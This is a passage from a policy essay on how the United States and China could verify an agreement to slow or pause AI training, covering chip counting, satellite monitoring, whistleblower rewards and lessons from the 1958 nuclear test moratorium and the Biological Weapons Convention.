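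American and Chinese officials had held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* reports that the statement took more than a year to negotiate. The Geneva channel then disappeared when the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Patell and Guest would call this a type shift, and it ended a channel that had required no sacrifice from either side.

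American policy on chips is better evidence of the government's intentions than these statements, because it costs American companies sales. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Bessent said afterwards that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, which would rule out Patell and Guest's idea of depositing chips there.

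### What a rival would need to see

If the United States and China agreed to stop large training runs, each would need to know what the other's declared data centres were doing and whether the other had undeclared ones.

A rough calculation shows what verifiers would be looking for. One of Nvidia's H100 chips can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second while training a model, and draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, needs about 69 million hours of chip time. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would finish in 29 days and draw about 140 megawatts. With 10,000 chips, the run would take 290 days but draw only 14 megawatts, which a large factory might use.

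Satellites can find the larger site by its size, cooling equipment and power lines. They would have more trouble finding the smaller one, especially inside an existing industrial building. Inspectors could look for hidden sites by counting chips as they leave the factory and comparing the total with the number in declared data centres. But if a country owned five million chips and inspectors accounted for 98% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to complete a forbidden training run in a month. The count also becomes less reliable as China makes more of its own chips.

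Finding out what a chip is computing is even harder. A data centre that serves customers looks much the same from outside as one that trains a new model. Even from inside, reinforcement learning can look like ordinary use, because the model spends much of its training time producing answers.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check whether developers follow rules on training large models. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a training record to show inspectors how the run had produced those snapshots. Inspectors could then repeat the calculations for randomly chosen parts of the record. If 2% of the parts were false, checking 100 of them would have an 87% chance of finding a false one. The method would not cover chips that the inspectors didn't know existed.

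*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several verification methods at once because each has gaps. It describes six largely independent layers: one consists of security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. It concludes that states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. But many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat.

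If each of six independent verification layers had a 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 95% of violations. If four of them shared a flaw and all failed, the remaining two would catch only 64%. Extra layers also raise more false alarms. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a violation in a given year, an honest country would face at least one false alarm in about one year in four. Requiring two layers to agree would cut that to about 3% of years, but would cut the chance of catching a real violation to 77%.

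| Method | Readiness | What it could miss | Secrets it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and power records | In use | Small or disguised sites; what the chips compute | Few |
| Counting chips from the factory onwards | Partly available | Smuggled chips, old stocks and secret factories | Suppliers and military orders |
| Visits to data centres | Possible soon after an agreement | Undeclared sites; work between visits | Site security, chip numbers and perhaps military work |
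| Devices attached to chips | Needs development and testing | Chips without the devices | The size of a model and how people use it |
| Security features inside chips | Needs stronger designs, then years to replace old chips | Older or altered chips | Code and weights, if the features have flaws |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Possible now, though harder in closed societies | Small, loyal or frightened teams | Anything the employee knows |
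| Intelligence agencies | In use | Whatever they fail to notice | The accuser's own sources, if it publishes its evidence |

The need to protect secrets could prevent an agreement even if the verification methods worked. A chip that reports to a foreign government could help that government steal a model, and a list of data centres would be useful to anyone planning to attack them. But a state that refuses to show anything has to rely on its rival's trust, and the United States and China trust each other little.

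### Research on showing good intentions

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and a co-author of the six-layer proposal, thinks governments and companies should treat this as an urgent research problem. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, he argues that developers will cut corners to avoid being overtaken if they can't tell whether others are taking precautions, and that knowing would give them more room to be careful.

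Brundage calls a developer benign if it is not a significant danger to third parties. Outsiders would need high confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or let anyone steal its technology. They would also need to know that its statements about safety and use are complete and accurate, and that it is not planning deliberate harm. If its plans changed, outsiders would have to notice early enough to respond.

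That is a demanding standard, and he says, writing before the 2024 American election, that no company's testing before release had come close to meeting it. A slowdown requires less in one respect, because a state would have to show only that it was not training large models, whatever it intended to do with the models it already had. But a developer could also prove that its work was safe without slowing down.

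Brundage would start by deciding what information outsiders need and how a developer could provide it without revealing too much. Rivals could release it in stages, as each sees the other do the same, or have a neutral auditor confirm a claim without publishing the evidence. He also wants governments to track computing power well enough to rule out large secret projects, because otherwise proof that one project is safe is little evidence that the others are.

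Brundage's most original proposal is a worldwide system of rewards for people who expose false claims, modelled on the bounties that American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud. If 200 people know about a secret data centre and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 people it is only 18%, so this method would be weaker if AI systems replaced most of the staff. He warns that rewards could also tempt people to invent violations, and that informants in military projects could be in great danger.

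He suggests testing the methods in public trials before anyone depends on them. His model is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured underground nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A trial on AI could begin with ordinary commercial data centres, where both sides would have less to hide. Governments would give up much less in a trial than in a slowdown, so one that refused a trial would give its rival a reason to doubt its larger promises.

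Brundage accepts that governments may not want to look harmless, because they may prefer to keep their options open or frighten an enemy. Better methods would help a government that wants others to believe it, but would not make a government want to slow AI development.

### Amodei's ladder of agreements

In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with authoritarian governments from most to least feasible, the Los Angeles Times reported. Governments could start by banning a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. They could then agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder to agree on, and the hardest would be "full pacing, or even 'pause'", which would limit AI development as a whole.

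Verification becomes more necessary with each step because governments must give up more. In the earlier model, a promise holds only if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain from cheating. Suppose the penalty is always 20 and the gain from cheating rises with each step. The figures below are invented.

| Agreement | What a rival would have to check | Gain from cheating | Chance of detection needed |
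|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow uses | Whether anyone uses AI for the forbidden work | 1 | 5% |
| Tests before release | Whether the released model is the one that passed | 4 | 20% |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | How much AI contributes to research inside companies | 10 | 50% |
| Full pacing or pause | Whether large-scale development continues anywhere | 18 | 90% |

A ban on narrow uses of AI may be almost impossible to check, since a few people could break it with a model their government already has. It could still hold, because a government gains little from helping terrorists build weapons that might also kill its own citizens. A government would have more to gain from a secret military programme, and so more reason to break a ban on one.

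Testing before release is easier to monitor, because releases are public. Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the model they tested and compare it with that of the released model. But they would learn nothing about a model that a company kept for its own use. A test of hacking ability would also show a rival government what the model could do.

Amodei argues that slowing AI self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage", and compares it to Cold War limits on missiles. The comparison helps explain the incentives, because two countries can both slow down without changing which is ahead. It is less useful for verification. Countries could count each other's missile silos by satellite, but there is no agreed unit for the speed of AI research, which happens on the same chips that companies use for everything else. Governments might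 have to limit the computing power used for research instead, and inspectors would then have to distinguish research from ordinary business use.

Within any one data centre, a pause would therefore be easier to check than a speed limit, because inspectors could look for large training runs of any kind. It would be harder to check across a whole country, because a single hidden site could defeat it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. By the figures above, 16 of these chips draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles. No satellite could find a cluster that small, so a pause that strict would depend on counting chips and on whistleblowers.

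### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons between November 1958 and September 1961 without signing a treaty. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March 1958, after finishing a series of tests, but the United States and Britain kept testing. In August, President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin, if the Soviet Union also stopped. He made any extension depend on progress towards inspections.

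The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its promise, but that the country would keep to the halt for the time being. In December 1959 he declared it free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. The Soviet government had said it would not test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. This gave Soviet leaders an excuse to resume, much like the one companies get from the release clauses in their safety frameworks.

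Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from far away. Small underground ones were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and the negotiators could not agree on how many inspections to allow. Neither side could see the other's preparations for new tests. The United States also secretly carried out experiments at Los Alamos with nuclear yields it considered too small to count as tests.

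On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and exploded more than 50 devices in about two months, including the most powerful bomb in history. It lost some goodwill by breaking the halt, but less than American officials had hoped. A conference of non-aligned countries opened in Belgrade on the same day, and its criticism was mild. The main penalty was that the United States resumed too. It tested underground within two weeks but not in the atmosphere until April 1962, so the Soviet Union's preparations gave it a lead of several months. President Kennedy said that the United States had learned from the experience "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

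The model predicts most of this. A large test was almost certain to be detected, but the penalty was small, so the promise lasted only while neither side badly wanted to test. It still held for nearly three years, longer than a purely cynical view would suggest. In 1963 the three countries banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could monitor the others with its own instruments, but still allowed underground tests.

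A halt to AI training would be harder to monitor in some ways than a halt to nuclear tests, because a training run releases no fallout and doesn't shake the ground. The incentives also differ, since stopping nuclear tests cost no company its revenue and neither side expected one more test to win the Cold War. But inspectors would have longer to find a large training run, which needs weeks of electricity and a building full of chips, while a bomb test is over in an instant. The closest parallel is that Soviet laboratories continued their preparations during the moratorium, as AI researchers would if an agreement stopped only large training runs.

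### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was a permanent treaty that took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. They could keep germs and toxins for peaceful purposes, in suitable quantities, but the treaty provided no inspectors to check that the purposes were peaceful. A country that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

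The Soviet Union signed and ratified the Biological Weapons Convention, then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and they kept to that story for more than a decade.

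Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. In the earlier example, 200 people who each had a 1% chance of talking per year would probably expose a secret within a year. The Soviet programme had far more staff and stayed largely hidden for about 16 years, because a police state can reduce each person's chance of talking to well below 1%, and people's decisions to stay silent are not independent. Brundage's rewards would have to overcome the fear of talking in such a state.

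The Soviet Union faced almost no consequences while it was violating the treaty. Other countries were suspicious after Sverdlovsk, but they had no proof that would have persuaded a doubtful government and no way to overcome the Soviet veto. Without inspections, the treaty also did less to reassure the rivals of members that complied. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their former weapons sites in 1991.

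The United States gave up its biological weapons, but it had decided to do so in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. It had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones, so it had little to gain from cheating. An unverified promise can hold in that case, though the treaty then adds little to what the country would have done anyway. Governments that say "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins" have a much stronger reason to cheat.

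AI is easier to inspect than biology in one way, because the most advanced models still need enormous numbers of chips, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit into an ordinary building and look like a vaccine factory. This advantage will shrink if better methods let developers train dangerous models with less computing power. Concern about companies' secrets could also block AI inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it argued that they would expose commercial and defence secrets and still fail to catch cheats.
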